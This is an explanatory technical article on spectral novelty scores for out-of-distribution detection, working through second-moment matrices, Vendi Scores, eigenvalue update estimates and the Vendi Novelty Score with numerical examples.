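# Spectral novelty scores for out-of-distribution detection

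## What is a novelty score, and what is a feature second-moment matrix?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. A novelty score is a number used to make this decision, and a higher score means that the input is less like the known, in-distribution (ID) data. Spectral novelty scores summarise a neural network's internal descriptions of the known data in a matrix. They then measure how far one more input would shift the matrix's eigenvalues, which record how the data spread over different directions. A recent example is the Vendi Novelty Score, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) proposed for image classifiers in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

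### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

An image classifier outputs one number, called a logit, for each known class. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1 over the known classes, with no entry for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence, even though it looks like neither. A probability of 99% for "cat" means only that the input falls far on the cat side by the features that separate cats from dogs.

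*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this problem occurs in ReLU networks, a common type whose units pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. These networks divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters one region and stays there. The gap between the largest logit and each of the others then grows linearly with the factor, and since softmax exponentiates those gaps, the confidence tends to 100%. This holds for almost any starting input, under a weak condition on the weights.

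Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly cover real images, because pixel values have an upper limit. They also measured confidence on real images, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Its average top confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Low confidence is the oldest novelty score in the field. The 15-point difference makes it usable, but it is a weak score because many house numbers get the same confidence as many trucks.

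A post-hoc detector leaves the trained network unchanged. It computes a score from quantities the network already produces and flags the input as OOD when the score passes a threshold. This is practical because, as *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) points out, the best models often come from pretraining on huge datasets, some of them private, so retraining is rarely an option. Post-hoc detectors may use the logits, the layer before them, or both. The operator decides how to handle a flagged input, for example by sending it to a human reviewer or having the system decline to answer.

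### Near-OOD, far-OOD and two error measures

The difficulty of the task depends on what the novel inputs look like. Near-OOD inputs resemble the known classes more than far-OOD inputs do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for these detectors, separates the two groups by content for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects, such as bottles or apples, but from other classes. Its far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes. An input counts as novel here only if its class is new, so a good system should still recognise a blurry photograph of a dog as a dog.

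The 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, the larger standard dataset, are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to separate near-OOD from far-OOD by meaning. They instead sorted its OOD test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet by construction, and the order of difficulty might well be different for a detector with unusual weaknesses.

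The literature mostly uses two measures. Suppose a detector gives 20 known images the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and gives five novel images the scores 8.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. Pairing each of the 5 novel images with each of the 20 known images gives 100 pairs. The novel image at 8.5 outscores 8 known images, the one at 18.5 outscores 18, and the other three outscore all 20. The novel image therefore scores higher in 86 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 86%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

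FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Here the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 known images, so every image with a score up to 19 passes. That includes two of the five novel images, at 8.5 and 18.5, which gives an FPR95 of 40%. The same detector looks good on AUROC and poor on FPR95 because AUROC pools all possible thresholds, while FPR95 uses a single one that rejects few ID inputs. The confidence score of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network similarly had an AUROC of 85% on house numbers but a false positive rate of 78%.

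*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that papers disagree about which class counts as "positive", so two figures both called FPR95 can be different metrics. The first release of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) treats ID inputs as positives, and version 1.5 treats OOD inputs as positives. Under the second convention, the detector above must catch at least 95% of the novel images, which means all five. It then has to flag every image scoring 8.5 or more, including 12 of the 20 known images, so its FPR95 becomes 60%. The AUROC is 86% under either convention. The first convention is preferable because its threshold depends only on known data, which is all an operator has before novel inputs arrive.

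### Feature vectors and their length

The feature vector $h$ is the output of the network's penultimate layer, a list of numbers that describes the input. It has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 768 in the transformer ViT-B/16. The logits are a linear function of $h$, so $h$ already contains much of what the network has extracted from the image.

Pasarkar and Dieng first scale every feature vector to length 1. For example, $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Müller and Hein's work on an older detector, the Mahalanobis distance, gives a good reason for this step. That detector measures how far an input lies from the class averages relative to the data's own spread. In several networks, they found that the length of $h$ varied strongly both between and within classes, which distorted the score. Inputs with short vectors tended to be scored as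 familiar whether or not they belonged to a known class. Single-colour images, which should be easy to detect, often produce short vectors and were missed for that reason. Scaling keeps only the direction of $h$. This could in principle discard useful information in the length, but scaling consistently improved detection in Müller and Hein's tests on 44 ImageNet models.

### A second-moment matrix by hand

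Now take a reference set, meaning the $N$ known feature vectors against which the detector will judge a new input. It could be the whole training set or a single class. With only two features and four vectors of length 1, it might be

$$(1, 0), \quad (0, 1), \quad (0.8, 0.6), \quad (0.6, 0.8).$$

For each vector, form the table of all products of its entries, $hh^\top$. For $(0.8, 0.6)$ this table has 0.64 and 0.36 on the diagonal and 0.48 in the other two places. The second-moment matrix $\rho$ is the average of these tables:

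$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i h_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.50 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Multiplying $\rho$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(0.74, 0.74)$, and by $(1, -1)$ gives $(0.26, -0.26)$, so the eigenvalues are 0.74 and 0.26. Scaled to length 1, the top eigenvector is $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other is $w = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$.

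What do these numbers measure? For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$v^\top \rho\, v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v^\top h_i)^2,$$

which is the average squared component of the reference vectors along $v$, or their energy in that direction. Because everything has length 1, $v^\top h_i$ is simply the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $h_i$. Setting $v = u$ turns the left side into the top eigenvalue $\lambda$. The squared cosine $(u^\top h)^2$ is the alignment of $h$ with the top eigenvector, written $\alpha$, so the top eigenvalue equals the average alignment of the reference set. The four vectors confirm it:

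| Reference vector | Squared cosine with $u$ | Squared cosine with $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.26 |

No other direction has a higher average than $u$. The eigenvalues would be 1 and 0 if all four vectors were identical, and 0.5 each if the energy were spread evenly. Real classes are closer to the first case. In three ImageNet models, Pasarkar and Dieng found that the largest eigenvalue of a class's matrix was on average about ten times the second largest.

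### What changes when the mean is subtracted

Readers who know principal component analysis will expect the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ here, which is the same average taken after subtracting the mean vector $\mu$. The two are easy to confuse, and on these four vectors they give opposite pictures. The mean is $(0.6, 0.6)$, and

$$\Sigma = \rho - \mu\mu^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.14 & -0.12 \\ -0.12 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

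Its eigenvectors are again $u$ and $w$, but $w$ now has the larger eigenvalue, 0.26, and $u$ has only 0.02. The order changes because all four vectors point roughly up and to the right from the origin, along $u$, but vary around their own centre almost entirely along $w$.

The top eigenvalue of $\rho$ splits into these two parts, $\lambda = (u^\top\mu)^2 + u^\top\Sigma u$, or $0.74 = 0.72 + 0.02$, so almost all of it comes from the mean. The example is tidier than real data because the mean lies exactly along $u$, but Gordon, Cerezo and colleagues (2022) report in *Covariance matrix preparation for quantum principal component analysis* that the top eigenvector of an uncentred matrix is often nearly parallel to the mean. High alignment with $u$ therefore tends to mean that a vector points in the same direction as the average known input, whereas high alignment with the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$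 means that it deviates from the average in the way known inputs usually do. A new vector lying exactly along $w$ has alignment 0 under $\rho$ and 1 under $\Sigma$.

When all the data are non-negative, the top eigenvector of the uncentred matrix has, under mild conditions, only positive entries. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) notes that centring destroys this property. For example, the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$ above has one entry of each sign. Gordon and colleagues show that using the uncentred matrix amounts to ordinary principal component analysis on the data together with their mirror image, where every $h$ has a partner $-h$. Two inputs that point in exactly opposite directions therefore count as the same.

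### Why the name "density matrix"

The diagonal entries of $hh^\top$ add up to the squared length of $h$, which is 1 after scaling. The average of these matrices, $\rho$, therefore also has a trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) of 1. Since the trace of a matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues, the eigenvalues of $\rho$ sum to 1. None of them can be negative, because each is an average of squares. Physicists call a matrix with these two properties a density matrix and use it to describe the state of a quantum system. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*, use the term for ordinary data, with no quantum physics involved. The eigenvalues form a probability distribution, so any formula for the entropy of a distribution applies to them, and the result measures how diverse the data are. The covariance matrix in the example has a trace of 0.28, so it would need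 rescaling to be a density matrix.

The fixed total matters for what follows. When a new input with feature vector $h$ joins a reference set of $N$ vectors, the matrix becomes

$$\rho' = \frac{N\rho + hh^\top}{N+1},$$

and its trace is still 1. The newcomer can't add to the total energy. It can only shift how the directions share it, towards the directions that already dominate or away from them. A spectral novelty score puts a number on that shift, and so rests on a hypothetical question: if this input joined the reference set, what would change?

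## Why does a change in the largest eigenvalue measure novelty?

Pasarkar and Dieng turn the shift in the eigenvalues of $\rho$ into a score by comparing the diversity of the reference set before and after adding the new input. They measure diversity with the Vendi Score, an effective number of distinct items. One version of the Vendi Score depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

### The Vendi Score and its orders

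Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where the diversity of a habitat is the exponential of the entropy of its species shares. Ten equally common species have an entropy of $\log 10$ and therefore a diversity of 10. If one of the ten makes up nearly the whole population, the figure drops towards 1. This formula is awkward for machine learning because somebody must first sort the items into species, and any two species count as completely different. Friedman and Dieng avoid both problems by replacing the species shares with the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix:

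$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big), \qquad 0 \log 0 = 0.$$

Their similarity matrix has one row and one column per item, and each entry is the similarity of two items divided by $N$. If the similarity is the cosine between feature vectors, this matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $\rho$. Stack the $N$ vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, so that $\rho = X^\top X/N$ and the similarity matrix is $XX^\top/N$. If $\rho v = \lambda_i v$, multiplying both sides by $X$ gives $(XX^\top/N)(Xv) = \lambda_i (Xv)$. We can therefore compute the score from $\rho$, whose size depends on the number of features, not the number of items.

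Eigenvalues are a sensible stand-in for species shares because the two are equal in the case ecologists assume, where items in the same group are identical and items in different groups have zero similarity. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) proves that the non-zero eigenvalues are then exactly the group shares. For example, nine copies of one vector plus one vector orthogonal to them give non-zero eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1. If all items are identical, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 1, the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. If $n$ items are all orthogonal to each other, all $n$ eigenvalues are $1/n$, the entropy is $\log n$ and the score is $n$. Real feature vectors fall between these extremes.

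The same paper carries over the ecologists' whole family of diversity numbers, which differ in an order $q \geq 0$:

$$\mathrm{VS}_q = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{1-q} \log \sum_i \lambda_i^q\Big).$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes the original score. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the large eigenvalues, and two of the larger orders have simple forms:

$$\mathrm{VS}_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^2)}, \qquad \mathrm{VS}_\infty = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

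The second holds because for very large $q$ the top eigenvalue's term $\lambda^q$ dominates the sum, and $\frac{1}{1-q}\log \lambda^q$ tends to $-\log\lambda$. $\mathrm{VS}_2$ is also 1 divided by the average squared similarity of two random items, a formula that Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) give for whole distributions in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*. The table shows the three orders for some small sets. The last row is the four-vector reference set from the previous section.

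| Set | Non-zero eigenvalues | VS₁ | VS₂ | VS∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten orthogonal items | 0.1, ten times | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine identical items, one orthogonal to them | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| The four vectors | 0.74, 0.26 | 1.77 | 1.63 | 1.35 |

$\mathrm{VS}_2$ always lies between $\mathrm{VS}_\infty$ and $\mathrm{VS}_\infty^2$, because the eigenvalues sum to 1 and the largest is $\lambda$, so the sum of their squares lies between $\lambda^2$ and $\lambda$. When one direction holds nearly all the energy, both scores are therefore close to 1.

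$\mathrm{VS}_\infty$ discards a lot of information because it depends only on the largest eigenvalue. It is 2 both for two eigenvalues of 0.5 and for one of 0.5 with five of 0.1, although $\mathrm{VS}_2$ rises from 2 to 3.3. In toy sets of coloured shapes, Pasarkar and Dieng found that the score rose at every order they tried except infinity when colour and shape became less correlated. They recommend small orders for measuring diversity and order infinity for spotting duplicates, which makes $\mathrm{VS}_\infty$ a slightly odd basis for a diversity argument. But they also found it less sensitive to variation among members of the same class. This is plausibly what a novelty detector needs, since one more ordinary variation on a dog shouldn't be flagged as novel.

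Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 measures track diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built series of five datasets in which only one thing changed: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories lay. They then checked whether each measure ranked the five correctly. On simulated vectors, the Vendi Scores of order 1 and order 2 (the latter under the name Rényi Kernel Entropy) had rank correlations of at least 0.9 with the true order for all three kinds of change. On sentences from Wikipedia, no measure did that well, and the order-1 score averaged 0.77. So the eigenvalues carry information about diversity, but it is noisier on real embeddings. They did not test the order-infinity score.

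### From choosing experiments to flagging inputs

$\mathrm{VS}_\infty$ is $1/\lambda$, so an input that lowers the largest eigenvalue raises the diversity of the set. Scoring a candidate by how much diversity it would add predates its use in OOD detection. Nguyen and Dieng (2024), in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*, used it to choose experiments in active learning. In their typical case, a scientist has a large database of molecules, few of which bind to the target protein, and a costly laboratory test for binding. Choosing the molecule most likely to bind tends to produce many near-copies of the first success, so Nguyen and Dieng choose the molecule that gives the largest expected increase in the Vendi Score of the successes found so far.

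When the laboratory tests several molecules at once, computing that expectation exactly takes too much computation, so the method builds the batch one molecule at a time. At each step it adds the candidate that gives the largest product of the Vendi Score and the average predicted probability of success. The probability matters because the most unusual molecule in a database may well be useless. Across the tasks tested, the method made 70% to 170% more effective discoveries than the baselines.

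A novelty detector uses the same kind of increment for the opposite purpose. It keeps the reference set fixed and calculates how much the largest eigenvalue would increase if the new input were added. A large increase is a reason for distrust.

In *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) look for odd items already in a dataset, so they remove each item in turn and measure how much diversity falls. Their formula for a general order $q$ uses the whole spectrum. For the largest eigenvalue alone, removing an item gives the same score as adding it, up to small corrections.

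### The exact eigenvalues after one more item

The matrix after the update is $\rho' = (N\rho + hh^\top)/(N+1)$. To find its eigenvalues, suppose that $v$ is an eigenvector of $N\rho + hh^\top$ with eigenvalue $t$. Then $h(h^\top v) = (t I - N\rho)v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which means that $v$ is a multiple of $(tI - N\rho)^{-1}h$. Taking the inner product with $h$ and cancelling the common factor leaves

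$$\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{t - N\lambda_i} = 1, \qquad \alpha_i = (u_i^\top h)^2.$$

Here $u_i$ is the eigenvector of $\rho$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of the new vector's energy along $u_i$. The shares add up to 1, and $\alpha_1$ is the alignment $\alpha$. This equation is called the secular equation, and its solutions, divided by $N+1$, are the new eigenvalues, with two exceptions. If $h$ has no energy along $u_i$, the corresponding eigenvalue of $N\rho$ stays the same. If an eigenvalue of $N\rho$ is repeated, at least one copy of it stays the same.

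*On Renyi Entropy Power Inequalities* (2016) quotes a classical result of Bunch and colleagues that describes where the solutions lie. Before the division by $N+1$, adding the new sample lowers no eigenvalue and raises their sum by exactly 1, and no eigenvalue passes the old value of the one above it. The division then shrinks every eigenvalue slightly, so the top eigenvalue grows only if its share of the increase is larger than its current share of the sum.

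Write $s$ for the part of the unit that the top eigenvalue receives, so that $\lambda' = (N\lambda + s)/(N+1)$. In terms of $s$, the secular equation becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{s} + \sum_{i \geq 2} \frac{\alpha_i}{s + N(\lambda - \lambda_i)} = 1.$$

If the top eigenvalue is much larger than the others and $N$ is large, the denominators in the sum are very large, so the sum is close to zero and $s \approx \alpha$.

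### The estimate and its direction of error

Setting $s = \alpha$ gives the estimate that Pasarkar and Dieng use for the new top eigenvalue:

$$\hat\lambda' = \frac{N\lambda + \alpha}{N+1}.$$

Spectral novelty scores use an estimate of the change in the largest eigenvalue because the exact value takes more computation. A fresh eigendecomposition takes on the order of $D^3$ operations for $D$ features, or roughly 9 billion for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50. The estimate needs only the inner product of $h$ with a stored vector $u$.

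The estimate never exceeds the true top eigenvalue. The top eigenvalue of $\rho'$ is the largest value of $v^\top \rho' v$ over all unit vectors $v$, and the estimate, $(N\lambda + \alpha)/(N+1)$, is the value of this expression at the old top eigenvector $u$. The new item can tilt the top eigenvector towards itself, and the true eigenvalue is then larger than the estimate. Since a lower eigenvalue means more diversity, the estimate can overstate an input's novelty but never understate it. When an item leaves the set, a similar argument shows that the estimate can only understate the item's novelty.

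The size of the error follows from the equation for $s$. Multiplying it by $s$, and using the fact that $s$ is at most 1, gives

$$0 \;\leq\; s - \alpha \;\leq\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1 + N(\lambda - \lambda_2)},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue. Dividing by $N+1$ gives the error in the eigenvalue itself. For a fixed gap $\lambda - \lambda_2$, this error shrinks like $1/N^2$, as Pasarkar and Dieng state in Proposition 3.1 of their paper on the Vendi Novelty Score.

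### The novelty gain

The increase in log-diversity is $\log \mathrm{VS}_\infty(\rho') - \log \mathrm{VS}_\infty(\rho) = \log\lambda - \log\lambda'$. One item among $N$ changes it by an amount of order $1/N$, so Pasarkar and Dieng multiply by $N$ to make reference sets of different sizes comparable. Inserting the estimate gives

$$N\Big[\log\Big(1 + \frac1N\Big) - \log\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{N\lambda}\Big)\Big] = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\lambda} + O\Big(\frac1N\Big).$$

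The gain $1 - \alpha/\lambda$ compares an input's alignment with the leading direction $u$, $\alpha$, to the average alignment of the reference items, $\lambda$. An input that aligns as well as the average reference item has a gain of zero. If it aligns less, the gain is positive and the input counts as novel. The gain ranges from $1 - 1/\lambda$, for an input that lies along $u$, to 1, for an input at a right angle to $u$.

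Take $\rho = \mathrm{diag}(0.8, 0.2)$ and $N = 100$, and let the new vector be $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which has alignment $\alpha = 0.5$. The formula $1 - \alpha/\lambda$ gives $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 0.375$. Using the estimate without simplifying the logarithms, the new eigenvalue is $80.5/101 \approx 0.79703$ and the gain is about 0.372. For the exact value, the secular equation is

$$\frac{0.5}{s} + \frac{0.5}{s + 60} = 1,$$

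with the solution $s \approx 0.5042$. The new eigenvalue is then about 0.79707 and the gain about 0.367. The estimated gain is too high, as it must be, but only by about 0.005.

A positive gain doesn't mean that an input is OOD. In the four-vector reference set, two items have alignment 0.50 and two have 0.98, while $\lambda$ is 0.74. Their gains are about $+0.32$ and $-0.32$, so a cut-off of zero would classify half of the reference items as novel. The gains of the reference items always average exactly zero. Fresh items from the same source tend to score slightly higher, because $u$ is the direction that best fits the reference items.

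The exact increments are also positive on average for ordinary items. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the order-1 Vendi Score never falls as a random sample grows, and on ImageNet they found it was still rising at 20,000 images. The threshold must therefore come from the distribution of increments on known data, for example the value below which 95% of them fall.

Within a single reference set, $\lambda$ is constant, so ranking inputs by the gain is the same as ranking them by low alignment. Any two detectors that use the same $u$ therefore have the same AUROC, however they use $\lambda$. The eigenvalue matters when a detector compares or adds gains from several reference sets, such as one per class. For example, an alignment of 0.6 is low for a tight class with $\lambda = 0.9$ and gives a gain of $+0.33$. In a loose class with $\lambda = 0.3$, the same alignment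 is twice the average and gives a gain of $-1$.

### When the top two eigenvalues are close

The error bound depends on $N(\lambda - \lambda_2)$, the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, measured in items. A single new item can barely rotate the top eigenvector when the gap is hundreds of items, but it can replace that eigenvector with a different direction when the gap is less than one item.

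Consider a reference set of 100 items, half equal to $e_1 = (1,0)$ and half equal to $e_2 = (0,1)$. Then $\rho = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0.5)$ and the lead is zero, so every direction in the plane is a top eigenvector. Suppose the software returns $u = e_1$. A new input $h = e_2$ has alignment 0, so the estimated eigenvalue is $50/101$ and the estimated gain is about $+1$, the highest possible. But the sum of the tables now has 51 units of energy along $e_2$, so the exact eigenvalue is $51/101$ and the exact gain is about $-1$, the lowest possible for this set. The estimate therefore gives maximum novelty to an input identical to half the reference items. If the software had returned $u = e_2$, the same error would occur for $h = e_1$ instead.

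In this example, the eigenvalue estimate is off by $1/101$, which is of order $1/N$, not $1/N^2$. Proposition 3.1 is false without a condition on the gap between the top two eigenvalues, and it includes none. Pasarkar and Dieng's proof expands the top eigenvalue to first order around $\rho$, which works only if that eigenvalue is separate from the next. In their later paper on anomaly scores, they explicitly assume smoothness in the corresponding result for general $q$. The result for the largest eigenvalue needs a similar assumption because that eigenvalue isn't a smooth function of the matrix where the top two are equal.

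This is mostly a technical flaw for the class matrices in the experiments, because their top eigenvalues are dominant. Suppose a class has $\lambda = 0.5$, $\lambda_2 = 0.05$ and 1,300 images, about the size of a typical ImageNet class. The lead is then 585 items, and the estimated gain is too high by at most 0.0034. With only 13 images and the same eigenvalues, the lead would be about six items and the upper bound on the error would rise to 0.29. An error that large would not be negligible, though the actual error would usually be smaller.

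Replacing all the unknown eigenvalues with a single common value reduces the error and takes little computation. *Symmetric rank-one updates from partial spectrum with an application to out-of-sample extension* (2017) shows how to solve the secular equation this way when only the leading eigenvalues are known. If we store only $u$ and $\lambda$, the equation has two terms and reduces to a quadratic. The result is more accurate when the replaced eigenvalues are closer to the common value.

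Even when computed exactly, the change in the largest eigenvalue is a poor measure of novelty when the top two eigenvalues are nearly tied. If they are 0.51 and 0.49 and $N$ is 100, the first direction leads by two items, so it still has the largest eigenvalue after a new input $e_2$ is added. The exact gain of $e_2$ is then about $+1$, the same as its estimated gain, even though 49 of the 100 reference items could be identical to it.

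### Why the top eigenvector is close to the mean

What is the direction $u$ that the gain relies on? The eigenvector equation $\rho u = \lambda u$ gives a useful answer when written out:

$$u = \frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^N (u^\top h_i)\, h_i.$$

The top eigenvector $u$ is a weighted average of the reference vectors, with each vector weighted in proportion to its cosine with $u$. The ordinary mean $\mu$ weights them equally, so if the cosines are all similar, $u$ and $\mu$ point in nearly the same direction.

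The decomposition $\rho = \mu\mu^\top + \Sigma$ shows when the mean direction $m = \mu/\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the top eigenvector. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a paper on financial trading signals, shows that $m$ is the unique top eigenvector exactly when variation along $m$ is uncorrelated with variation perpendicular to it, and $m$ has more energy than any perpendicular direction. The four-vector set meets both requirements, with energies of 0.74 along $m$ and 0.26 perpendicular to it. If all perpendicular directions have the same energy, $m$ meets the second requirement with anything above an equal share of the total, which is about 0.05% for 2,048 features.

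Real features rarely meet the first requirement exactly, so the more useful results are about closeness. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, describe the claim that the first uncentred direction is almost the mean direction as a folk theorem, and give a condition under which it holds. In the notation used here, their condition amounts to

$$(u^\top m)^2 \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

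where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The mean must be long compared with how unevenly the data vary around it. Kim and You add that the condition becomes easier to meet as the number of items grows. This is misleading, because they state it with eigenvalues of an unaveraged matrix, which themselves grow in proportion to the number of items.

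Honeine proves a related inequality, $\lambda - \sigma_{\max} \leq (u^\top\mu)^2$. If subtracting the mean makes the largest eigenvalue drop sharply, the mean must have a large component along $u$.

A simpler bound holds when features are never negative, as in ResNet-50. The top eigenvector $u$ can then be chosen without negative entries, so its cosine with every reference vector lies between 0 and 1 and is at least as large as its square. Averaging over the reference set gives $u^\top\mu \geq \lambda$, and since the mean $\mu$ has length at most 1, the cosine between $u$ and $\mu$ is at least $\lambda$. A class with $\lambda = 0.9$ therefore has a top eigenvector within about 26 degrees of its mean. Transformer features can be negative, so for them the bound holds only if all the reference vectors lie on the same side of the origin along $u$.

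These are worst-case guarantees, and the two directions are usually closer, as *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) also reports. For example, the set of nine identical vectors and one orthogonal to them has mean $(0.9, 0.1)$, which is about 6 degrees from the majority because of the odd item. The top eigenvector is exactly $(1, 0)$, because an item at a right angle to $u$ has zero weight in the average above. The cosine between the two directions is 0.994, and the bound guarantees at least 0.9.

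If $u$ is close to $m$, the alignment is close to $(m^\top h)^2$, the squared cosine between the input and the mean of the reference set, and

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{\lambda} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\cos^2(h, \mu)}{\lambda}.$$

With one class as the reference set, the change in the largest eigenvalue then mostly measures the angle between a new input and the class mean, but the approximation can be loose for individual inputs. If $u$ and $m$ have a cosine of 0.99, they are 8 degrees apart. An input at 60 degrees from $m$ has a squared cosine of 0.25 with $m$, but its squared cosine with $u$ could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.38, depending on which side of the mean it lies. The two scores will rank most inputs similarly but can still disagree about inputs near the threshold.

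## How is the Vendi Novelty Score computed?

The Vendi Novelty Score (VNS) computes novelty gains for many reference sets and combines them. Pasarkar and Dieng treat the training images of each class as one reference set and the whole training set as another. A picture of an unknown animal may look ordinary next to a thousand kinds of object taken together but still differ from each of them. For a new input $x$, the score is

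$$\mathrm{VNS}(x) = \sum_{c \in T_K(x)} p_c(x)^\gamma\, G_c(x) \;-\; g\, G_{\text{all}}(x).$$

Here $G_c$ is the gain for class $c$, $G_{\text{all}}$ is the gain for the whole training set, and $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives class $c$. The sum runs over $T_K(x)$, the $K$ classes with the highest probabilities. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights depend on those probabilities, and $g$ is either 0 or 1. A higher score means a more novel input.

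### The exact order-2 update

For a class with $N$ training images, Pasarkar and Dieng measure diversity with $\mathrm{VS}_2 = 1/\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^2)$. Squaring the updated matrix $\rho' = (N\rho + hh^\top)/(N+1)$ gives

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\rho'^2) = \frac{N^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^2) + 2N\,h^\top\rho\,h + 1}{(N+1)^2}.$$

The 1 in the numerator is the trace of $(hh^\top)^2$ for a vector of length 1. This formula is exact and needs no eigenvectors. The gain is $N$ times the change in $\log \mathrm{VS}_2$, and for large $N$ it is close to

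$$2 - 2\,\frac{h^\top\rho\,h}{\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^2)}.$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the new input and the images in the class, and the denominator is the average squared cosine between two random images in the class. The gain is therefore zero when the new input resembles the class as much as its members resemble each other, and positive when it resembles them less.

### Keeping only the top eigenvalue

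In terms of eigenvalues, $h^\top\rho\,h = \sum_i \lambda_i\alpha_i$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2$. Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the first term of each sum, which leaves

$$G = N\left[\log \lambda^2 - \log\frac{N^2\lambda^2 + 2N\lambda\alpha + 1}{(N+1)^2}\right].$$

This rank-one version stores one vector and one number per class. Pasarkar and Dieng also argue that the smaller eigenvalues are noisy in small classes. In their tests, keeping more of them did not improve detection.

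Their main justification is that the first eigenvalue, $\lambda$, dominates the ImageNet class matrices of ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. On average it is about ten times the second, $\lambda_2$, so its square is about a hundred times as large. This comparison makes the approximation look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the many smaller eigenvalues, whose squares add up. The eigenvalues after the first sum to $1-\lambda$ and none exceeds $\lambda_2$, so their squares sum to at most $\lambda_2(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda_2 = \lambda/10$, this bound is about 4% of $\lambda^2$ when $\lambda = 0.7$, but about 23% when $\lambda = 0.3$. The average spectrum also doesn't show how many individual classes have a weak leading direction.

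The error for a single input can be larger than the error in the trace. Suppose a class has one eigenvalue of 0.7, one of 0.07 and 23 of 0.01, and an input has alignment 0.4 with the top eigenvector. The rank-one gain is about 0.86, regardless of where the rest of the input's energy lies. The exact gain is 0.87 if that energy lies in directions in which known members do not vary. It is only 0.70 if the energy all lies along the second eigenvector, because known members vary in that direction.

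Trained classifiers produce such lopsided spectra partly because of neural collapse, the tendency of a class's feature vectors to gather around their mean late in training. If they all coincided with the mean, $\rho$ would have a single non-zero eigenvalue of 1. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, argue that features already move this way early in training, so ordinary networks show part of the effect. Their detector, NCI, uses this idea. It measures the angle between an input's feature vector, after subtracting the overall mean, and the classifier's weight vector for the predicted class, then adds a term for the length of the feature vector.

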